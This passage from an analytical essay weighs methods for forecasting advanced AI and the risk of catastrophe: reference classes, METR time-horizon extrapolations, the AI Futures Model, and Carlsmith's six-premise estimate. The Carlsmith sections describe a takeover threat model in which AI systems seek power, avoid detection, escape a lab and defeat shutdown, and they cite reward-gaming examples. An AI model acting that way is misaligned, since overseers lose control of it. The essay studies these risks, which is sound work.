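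The record for AI is much thinner. Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and probably fewer than ten. He tried several standard curves, but none passed a test of fit. Depending on the curve, the estimated yearly chance of eight billion deaths ranged from zero to about 1 in 10,000. titotal thinks a fitted trend would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but would describe current AI systems rather than the future ones people worry about. Physics justifies extrapolating the trend for asteroids, but a self-driving car crash is not a small version of an AI system seizing power.

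### Whether any of these classes fits

Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of AI risk drawn from past events. They note that people have used animal extinctions, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI. They think none of these bears on the two central uncertainties: whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it. They accept that past events can offer qualitative insights, but they don't think a number derived from them can justify government policy.

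The objection is strongest on loss of control. AI developers can design and test their systems and decide when to release them, but mammoths had no such control over humans. Developers also have to worry that a system will hide its defects, which carmakers don't. Freitas-Groff recognises that being able to design AGI might make people safer than the megafauna were, but he also thinks that AGI's greater intelligence might make them less safe. The fossil record can't show which effect is larger.

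Defenders can reply that reference classes fit to varying degrees, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede. If a poorly fitting class is still some evidence, a forecaster should use it and allow for a wide margin of error. Davidson adds that several weak arguments from different classes can together narrow the range of reasonable values. Critics call this kind of debate "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate.

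The argument about combining weak classes works only if their errors don't all point the same way. That is fairly plausible for the date of AGI. Scientific fields that reached their goals make AGI look easy, while the rarity of transformative inventions makes it look hard, and the truth could well lie between them. The argument is much less convincing for catastrophe, because no class contains a case in which people built something more intelligent than themselves and tried to keep control of it. If that situation greatly raises or lowers the risk, all five estimates of extinction could be wrong in the same direction.

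A further reply is that the economist still has to give her money to somebody, so if she leaves AI out of her calculation for lack of a good reference class, she is in effect treating the risk as zero. This is a fair objection to ignoring the risk, but it shows only that she needs some estimate, not that she should base it on reference classes such as mammoths or product recalls.

The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project had in effect chosen different reference classes, which helps explain why they hardly changed their views. They couldn't have worked out which class to use by learning more facts about either one.

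### Which parameters have a base rate

Only one of the economist's four parameters, the arrival date, has a usable base rate. Even so, she should treat Davidson's estimate of a few per cent per decade as a starting point that stronger evidence about current systems can easily outweigh.

She has no usable base rate for the probability of catastrophe given arrival. The value of her work would differ by a factor of about 1,700 depending on whether that probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 6. The reference classes do count somewhat against extreme views. Only two of Freitas-Groff's extinction figures, the effect of humans on megafauna and a count of car models recalled for any defect, support a risk of around 50% or more, and he considers the second a poor guide to extinction. Somebody who thinks the risk is negligible has to explain why AI belongs with supernovae and asteroids, which don't pursue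 goals. But each side can keep its view by arguing that its favoured class is the right one.

Freitas-Groff suggests that the cost of protecting other species from extinction could be a benchmark for the share of risk that extra work removes, but didn't work it out. Conservationists can compare protected populations with unprotected ones, which nobody can do for humanity. The value of what the work would save has no base rate either, since past frequencies can't show how much future lives matter.

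## Models that forecast when advanced AI will arrive

Timeline models start from evidence about what AI systems can do, which Davidson's imaginary forecaster lacked. The modeller picks a measurable quantity, such as the computing power behind the largest AI systems, extends its past growth, and notes when it reaches the level she thinks advanced AI requires. The growth rate comes at least partly from data, but the required level rarely does, because nobody has yet built the AI in question.

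### Biological anchors

For several years the best-known model of this kind was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her answer depended on how much computation training would take with 2020 methods, how fast better methods reduce that amount, how fast computation gets cheaper, and how much a developer would spend on one system.

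Some historical data supported all but the first of these. Cotra assumed, roughly, that better methods halve the requirement every two to three years, that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and that spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. At those rates, developers can afford to train systems a thousand times more demanding after about eight years, or after about twelve once spending grows only as fast as the economy.

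Cotra had no record of how much computation would be needed, so she looked to biology for comparisons, which she called anchors. A brain may perform about 10^15 operations a second, though that figure is very uncertain. At that rate, it would perform 10^24 operations in the roughly 10^9 seconds it takes to reach the age of 30. At the other extreme, she estimated that all nervous systems over evolution performed about 10^41 operations. Most of the anchors in between are based on a neural network comparable to a brain, and differ in how long the network has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well.

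| Anchor | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|
| Computation of one brain during a human lifetime | 5% |
| Brain-like network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Brain-like network, feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Brain-like network, feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Network with about as much information as the human genome | 10% |
| Computation of all evolution | 10% |
| None of these | 10% |

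Each step from faster to slower feedback multiplies the computation required by about a thousand, which delays the date by eight to twelve years at Cotra's growth rates. No experiment had shown which feedback speed was right, and Cotra set the weights by personal judgement. Suppose the largest affordable system in some year has an 80% chance of being enough if fast feedback is sufficient, and a 20% chance if training needs slow feedback. Moving 15 percentage points of weight from slow to fast raises the overall chance for that year by nine percentage points, with no change in the data.

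In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because AI had improved faster than she expected in some areas. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", centred on AI that can automate research, and judged it more likely than before that fast feedback would be enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the amount of computation nature used is a poor guide to how much engineers will need. This objection is strong against any single anchor but weaker against the whole set, which spans 17 orders of magnitude and mainly helps a forecaster express how little she knows.

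### The length of task an AI can complete

More recent models are based on what AI systems accomplish. METR gives the systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also been timed doing. Systems usually succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and usually fail at much longer ones, so METR fits a curve to each system's results to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of 16 hours means that the system completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, however long the system takes.

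In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the longest horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the full series since 2019. To turn this into a forecast, a modeller chooses the horizon that advanced AI would need and calculates

wait = log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon) × doubling time

If the present horizon is 16 hours and the requirement is one working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of 125, which is about seven doublings.

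| Required horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 89 days each | Wait at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 0.8 years | 1.8 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 2.1 years | 4.6 years |
| Thirty working years (60,000 hours) | 11.9 | 2.9 years | 6.4 years |

Raising the requirement from one year to three adds about five months to the forecast at the faster rate and ten at the slower. Under steady exponential growth, even large disagreements about the requirement change the forecast fairly little. The doubling time matters more because the wait is proportional to it. Both rates come from METR's measurements, but the modeller still has to judge which period better predicts the next few years.

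She also has to start from a number that METR distrusts. In May 2026, METR cautioned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. If a system measured at 16 hours could really manage 32, the wait would be only one doubling shorter. The bigger problem is that all seven doublings in the example lie beyond the range METR could measure well.

METR has since updated its test suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". AI systems kept improving exponentially at some kinds of work but did worse where success depended on judgement.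 When METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

A doubling may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading systems crossed much of the easy stretch around 2024, so the 89-day figure may partly reflect that easier progress and overstate the pace of future progress.

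Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that the scale may mean little beyond horizons of about one month at 80% reliability. The example requires a horizon of a year, well past that point.

Horizons on test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests favour tidy tasks because a computer can mark them. Using OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI, he found that between June and October 2026 the length of real research tasks that systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers four months at one company. Staff who trust a system more may also give it harder work, which would hide some of its improvement.

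### AI 2027 and its critic

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described companies automating AI research within about two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, were among its co-authors. One version of the accompanying timelines model extrapolated METR's time horizons to the level of a "superhuman coder". It gave substantial weight to faster-than-exponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

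In June 2025, titotal criticized this model, mainly for assuming that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and the infinite series sums to 10T. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months whether it starts at a second or a day, so the measured present horizon hardly affects the forecast. He also showed that the model's curve fitted METR's past data poorly, and that other curves fitted at least as well and gave very different dates.

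Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors, but he defended faster-than-exponential growth. He argued that someone who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one-hour tasks to two-hour ones may take more. He also argued that an AI that could do everything people do, over any period, would in effect have an infinite horizon, so a curve that leads to such an AI must reach infinity at some date.

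These are reasonable grounds for expecting some acceleration, but they don't support 10% over any other figure, and the forecast depends heavily on that figure. If each doubling took only 2% less time than the last, the sum would be 50T, and the horizon would become infinite after 250 months instead of 50. The model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland chose a median of 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found.

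### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025 the team replaced its model with a more elaborate one, the AI Futures Model. It tracks effective compute, the computation that goes into the leading system, adjusted for software improvements. In the model, as effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the programming at AI companies, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster still. The main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

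The first edition used METR's horizons to set the effective compute that an automated coder would need. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which reflected new data, and the required horizon from three years to one, which reflected a change of mind. (His requirement uses the horizon at 80% success, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon for the same system.)

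In a simplified calculation that starts from an 80% horizon of one hour, reaching three working years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. The faster doubling time alone would cut this to 50 months, the lower requirement alone would cut it to 60, and both together would cut it to 44. The data therefore account for most of the shift in this example, but up to a third comes from the new opinion about what an automated coder has to be able to do. The real model allows for faster-than-exponential growth, which shortens all these times.

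By August the team thought the horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to set the requirement. For the first, they fitted the leading company's revenue to its systems' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and then guessed how much an automated coder would earn. They preferred the second, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

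Their simplest uplift model has three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. What doubles is uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. It has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads from August 2026 to May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives other dates:

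| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift of an automated coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The alternatives come from the paper's discussion. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April. The uplift of 1.2 was the upper end of a METR study, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 3.5 months comes from the employees' answers over time, and 32 is the typical requirement in the full model.

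The requirement matters least here, adding only about four months. Most of the spread comes from the present uplift, which researchers could in principle measure well but haven't. Kokotajlo chose 2 as a compromise between a survey whose estimate is probably too high and a study whose estimate is probably too low. He chose five months partly in deference to colleagues whose "subjective sense" is that the growth is slower than the surveys suggest.

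Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and horizons all gave him nearly the same date for the automated coder, and he became slightly more confident as a result. "I just made guesses about the parameters," he writes in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, adding that a computer then worked out the answers. The agreement would be stronger evidence if three people working independently had supplied the inputs. Someone who already expects an automated coder in 2027 or 2028 may guess parameters that produce those dates, even if he avoids looking at the results, and the update acknowledges in a footnote that this kind of unconscious bias is possible.

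Each author then adjusted the model's output by hand. Brendan Halstead thought it was too confident and lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. All the forecasts also assume that AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible. The economist can't use them directly, because she needs the date when AI will actually arrive, including any delay from regulation or a voluntary pause.

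### The November 2026 update

Three months later, the team changed its forecasts drastically after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, with access to internal test results and about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's systems had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

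In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

They now forecast a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team in the world and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the even-odds date for this at the end of 2028. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They tried several methods:

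| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste (the ability to choose worthwhile experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

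To get the February date, the authors ran the model many times with different inputs and discarded the runs that didn't match the new estimate. This is a standard way to learn from data, but the model had just been badly wrong, and the new date depends on the few runs in which it happened to be right. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. The method also treats the speed-up as known. Suppose instead that METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who had given the speed-up a 4% chance of being real should then raise that only to 25%.

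Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' systems. If AI accounts for four fifths of the increase in that last case, it contributes a factor of about 1.3. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so on this reading the result was not very surprising. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

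But METR had far better access than any outside forecaster, and was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the result. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the report and thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal system estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's overall progress had only doubled. With 12 as the present uplift, the three-input model would forecast that the automated coder arrives within four months.

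Critics of the update accept much of the evidence but dispute what follows from it. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) is less comfortable with METR's findings, which he had largely endorsed. He points out that they concern the automation of AI research, whereas people who expect slow progress usually doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field. That step might need data from outside AI research, which could take years to collect. METR's report doesn't address this step, so it shouldn't change the mind of someone who expects a long timeline because they doubt it. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He thinks much of the sudden revision is forecasters catching up with warnings from inside the companies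 that they should have heeded months earlier.

### How much of the spread comes from data

The August forecasts come close to an experiment on this question, because three people used the same model and could consult the same published evidence. These are their dates for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
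| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians span just over two years and the 90% dates span forty. The forecasters used the same milestone and model, so almost all of this spread must come from inputs set by judgement and from manual adjustments. Judgements can also shift without new evidence. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster described their position relative to Kokotajlo and Lifland, revised it after more thought, and said the views "aren't that stable on reflection".

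Forecasts can differ by as much again because they define advanced AI differently. On the same day in August, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about a year later than his median for an automated coder. The gap is larger when the milestone covers the whole economy, as it did for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median for AGI was 2050. Part of that larger gap comes from a disagreement that goes beyond definitions, of the kind Tadepalli describes, about whether progress in software carries over to other work.

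Forecasters do change their estimates in response to new data. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher went from about 2030 to 2027 in three months, mostly because of METR's report, a larger shift than the gap between his median and Kokotajlo's in August. But the data constrain forecasts much better for the near future than for the distant one. They rule out views on which AI is making little progress at programming, but the long right-hand tails of the forecasts depend on obstacles that nobody has met yet and that can't be predicted from trends.

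*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, reaches a similar view of the field. It finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree widely even when they share a definition of AGI. It also finds that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and treats this agreement as stronger evidence than any one method could give. The agreement deserves some weight, but the methods are less independent than they look, because survey respondents and market traders read about the same AI systems and the same METR chart as the modellers. The review adds that no AGI forecasts have yet resolved, so forecasters cannot use them to calibrate. It also calls for independent checks on influential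 models, which a blogger has provided for AI 2027.

How much the differences between these forecasts matter to the economist depends on how soon she can finish her work. Suppose it is useful only if she finishes before an automated coder exists. If she needs until January 2030, Lifland's August forecast gives her a 50% chance of being in time, Halstead's gives her 40%, and Kokotajlo's gives her little more than 10%, so the expected value of her work varies about fourfold with the choice of forecaster. If she could have finished by January 2027, all three would have given her a chance of about 90% or more.

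## Estimates that multiply the steps to catastrophe

Timeline models estimate only when the AI will arrive. To estimate the probability of catastrophe after that date, some analysts have borrowed a method from engineers. They divide the catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its engineers estimated the chance of a severe reactor accident by combining the chances of smaller, observable failures. This works when analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail. For advanced AI they can't, and most of the steps are events that nobody has seen. Forecasters therefore judge the probability of each step and multiply the results,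 hoping that small questions are easier to answer well than one large question.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which Carlsmith wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from power over people. His six premises describe how such systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming that the premises above it are true.

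| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
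| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

For the first premise, Carlsmith used his own forecast, informed by Cotra's biological anchors, Metaculus and an early AI Impacts survey. The economist can replace his 65% with a figure from a newer timeline, but even certainty about the first premise would raise the product only to 7.9%.

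His main reason for the second premise is that planning is useful, and seems necessary for tasks like running a company or designing experiments. But he notes that people have often been wrong about which human abilities a machine will need for a task. Self-driving cars, for example, drive with little understanding of what is going on around them. The premise looks better supported now than it did in 2021, since Jackson and colleagues list carrying out complex plans without supervision among the abilities of current language models.

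The third premise has some experimental support. When researchers rewarded an AI system for hitting green blocks along a boat-racing course, it drove in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI, AI players learned to seize and lock movable blocks and ramps without being rewarded for touching them. Carlsmith connects such cases to dangerous systems through instrumental convergence, the argument that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner with a faulty goal will tend to seek power.

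Some researchers, including Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose work Carlsmith cites, have tried to prove versions of this argument mathematically. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to these theorems. Carlsmith's case does not need the theorems, because he treats convergence as a claim about how real systems will behave. But without them it would rest on informal reasoning and toy experiments, and he says this part of the argument is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead.

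He gives the third premise only 40% because a system has to be safe only in the situations it meets, not in every conceivable one. Developers can also train against any power-seeking they observe and limit what a system can do.

Carlsmith supports the fourth and fifth premises mainly with analogies. Climate change suggests that competing actors may carry on despite clear warnings, whereas the limited spread of nuclear weapons and the ban on human cloning suggest that people can sometimes hold back. He expects smaller failures to come first and prompt a response. The fourth premise requires roughly six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, which he puts at about $160 billion. The fifth requires AI systems to go much further, getting computing power, money and labour while people try to stop them. He says he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

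In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, without saying which premises he had changed. Shorter timelines alone can't explain the increase, because even a probability of 100% for the first premise would raise the estimate only to 7.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about later steps or about dangers outside the six premises.

The economist can get a probability of catastrophe given arrival by leaving out the first premise, which raises the original 5.1% to 7.9%. That figure is probably too low for her purpose, because a system built in 2065 would have only five years to cause a catastrophe before Carlsmith's deadline.

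### Other people's numbers for the same premises

Open Philanthropy sent the report to reviewers and asked for their own probabilities. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked only for "a loose sense" of their views and admitted that the claims were imprecise. Carlsmith concedes that two people who disagree about a premise may have different events in mind.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, then decided that his probability for the fourth premise was too low and that 4% was closer. He was somewhat more hopeful about remedies than Carlsmith, but thought this difference was tiny compared with the uncertainty they shared.

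Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) compares his own estimates with those a group of superforecasters gave in May 2023. The superforecasters agreed with him much less than their overall estimate suggests.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
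| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first three premises a joint probability of 42%, twice his 21%. But they gave the last three a joint probability of only 0.5%, against his 25%. They expected developers to build systems that are hard to align, but they also expected people to contain the resulting problems.

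Most of the disagreement is about how societies respond to a crisis, so more evidence about how AI systems behave in tests wouldn't settle it. Some of the disagreement may also be about values. Someone who gives the sixth premise 40% may think a future run by AI systems could still go well, perhaps because the systems would be conscious or share some human aims.

The superforecasters' overall figure is five times the product of their answers about the separate steps. This may be because a group's typical answers to separate questions needn't multiply to its typical answer for the whole. The superforecasters may also have distrusted the product and adjusted their overall figure. Either way, the economist's estimate of the value of her work would differ fivefold depending on which of the group's two figures she used.

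### How small changes compound

Someone who gives each of six steps a 50% chance gets a total probability of 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Raising every step to 70% gives 0.7⁶, or 11.8%, which is more than seven times as high. A person could easily move from 50% to 70% on a question like Carlsmith's third premise after reading one good essay, and no experiment would show that either estimate was wrong.

The same happens with Carlsmith's own figures. If we keep the sixth premise's probability fixed and raise the other five by ten percentage points, the product becomes 12%. Lowering them by ten points gives 1.8%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

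Unrelated mistakes in different steps can cancel out, but a forecaster who is generally too optimistic or too pessimistic will err in the same direction at every step.

### Whether splitting an event lowers the answer

Critics say the method tends to produce estimates that are too low, a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the total. They also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they set the later probabilities too low.

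Suppose that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of six steps to catastrophe independently has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the true probability that all six happen is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.1⁶, or about 27%, which is 17 times as high. The 1.6% estimate is too low because it doesn't update on the earlier steps. If the first step happens, that is strong evidence that control is hard, so the second should get 82%, the third 89% and the rest about 90%.

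The method also misses routes that skip a step. Carlsmith notes that a system might escape from a laboratory without anyone choosing to use it, or that scientists might build one out of curiosity even if nobody had a strong incentive to. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power, so even the adjusted figure doesn't cover all catastrophic risk from AI.

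He accepts that these biases are possible but replies that a forecast with few steps can hide how much has to go wrong. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence because he already knew the answer to the longer version, and he says the check probably doesn't do much to remove bias.

Sceptics can make the opposite complaint, that six premises are too few, because the fifth may combine several steps. To take permanent control, AI systems might have to avoid detection, gather resources, defeat attempts to shut them down and then keep their power indefinitely. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before, the premise has a 41% chance, close to Carlsmith's figure. If each has a 60% chance, the premise has a 13% chance, and his overall estimate of catastrophe falls below 2%.

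There is no single right number of steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers much of the same material as Carlsmith but treats faulty goals and power-seeking as separate claims, while his third premise combines them. Correct conditional probabilities would multiply to the same overall probability however finely one divided the event, but people's estimates probably vary with the number of steps. The economist should therefore also ask forecasters for an overall estimate and treat a large gap between that and the multiplied estimate as a warning.

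### Ruin as the default

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*, praised the report but thought its estimate was much too low. Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, sees ruin as the default because, in his view, survival requires many things to all go right. People have to learn to align powerful systems, do it in time, and make sure that no careless developer undoes the work.

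A risk estimate can depend more on whether catastrophe or survival is split into steps than on any evidence about the steps. Someone who gives 60% to every question she finds hard will get a 22% risk of catastrophe if she multiplies the probabilities of three steps that catastrophe requires. If she instead multiplies the probabilities of three steps that survival requires, she will get a 22% chance of survival, and therefore a 78% risk of catastrophe.

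Eli Lifland makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks Carlsmith's framing leads people to ask how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when they should ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms, as six ways things could turn out well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. But each probability in that version is 100% minus the original, so the result had to agree with his first estimate. The restatement doesn't test a model in which safety requires several things to go right.

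He answers better when he explains why ruin might not be the default. An AI system that visibly misbehaves is hard to sell, so developers have commercial reasons to fix it. Early failures would bring recalls, laws and perhaps international agreements. He adds that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues, who are much more worried than average.

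The deadline also weakens Soares's objection as a criticism of the 5%. Humanity could reach 2070 without a catastrophe and without having made itself permanently safe. That is less reassuring for the economist, who cares about the whole future, because the danger would remain after 2070.

A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter found far too confident. Carlsmith's doubt about detailed visions supports a lower estimate, since most specific disasters that people imagine never occur. The two start from different assumptions about what normally happens, as forecasters do when they choose different reference classes.

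### Froolow's simulation

The estimates so far use a single probability for each step. In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), Froolow objected that this hides how widely people disagree. He entered the essay in a contest where a philanthropic fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk.

Froolow collected many people's answers to questions based on Carlsmith's premises. He then simulated many possible worlds, drawing a value for each step from the spread of answers and multiplying the values to get each world's level of risk. About a third of the simulated worlds had a risk below 1%, while 7.6% had a risk above 35%. He summarised the results with the geometric mean of odds, which gave 1.6%. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65%, six times as high.

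The lower figure comes from the averaging rule, not from the simulation. If the simulation draws each step independently, the arithmetic mean of the simulated risks is the product of the average answers for each step, which requires no simulation to calculate.

Commenters argued that the arithmetic mean is the right one for this purpose. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 0.1% and an even chance that it is 50%. In 1,000 such cases, we would expect 0.5 catastrophes from the 500 lower-risk cases and 250 from the 500 higher-risk ones, so the overall risk is about 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3%, and someone who accepted bets at that rate would lose heavily.

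Froolow replied that he was combining forecasts, for which the geometric rule has good support, and that neither average mattered as much as the whole distribution. The geometric rule is a reasonable way to pool his respondents' answers if they were all estimating a single risk and made different mistakes. But he described the results as worlds we might live in, some safe and some dangerous, and the risks of possible worlds should be averaged arithmetically. One commenter proposed using both rules, pooling the forecasts for each step geometrically and then averaging arithmetically over the remaining uncertainty. The same commenter noted that 9.65% was close to what the fund already believed, so by that figure the essay gave the fund no reason to change its estimate.

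Froolow is right that a distribution can matter for decisions. If the economist's work removes the same share of the risk in both of the worlds described above, she needs only the 25%. If it helps only in the world where the risk was already 0.1%, perhaps because alignment is hopeless in the other, its value falls by a factor of 500. To use the distribution this way, she has to know what makes the dangerous worlds dangerous and whether her work could change it, and she can't learn that from a spread of survey answers.

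### Narrower models

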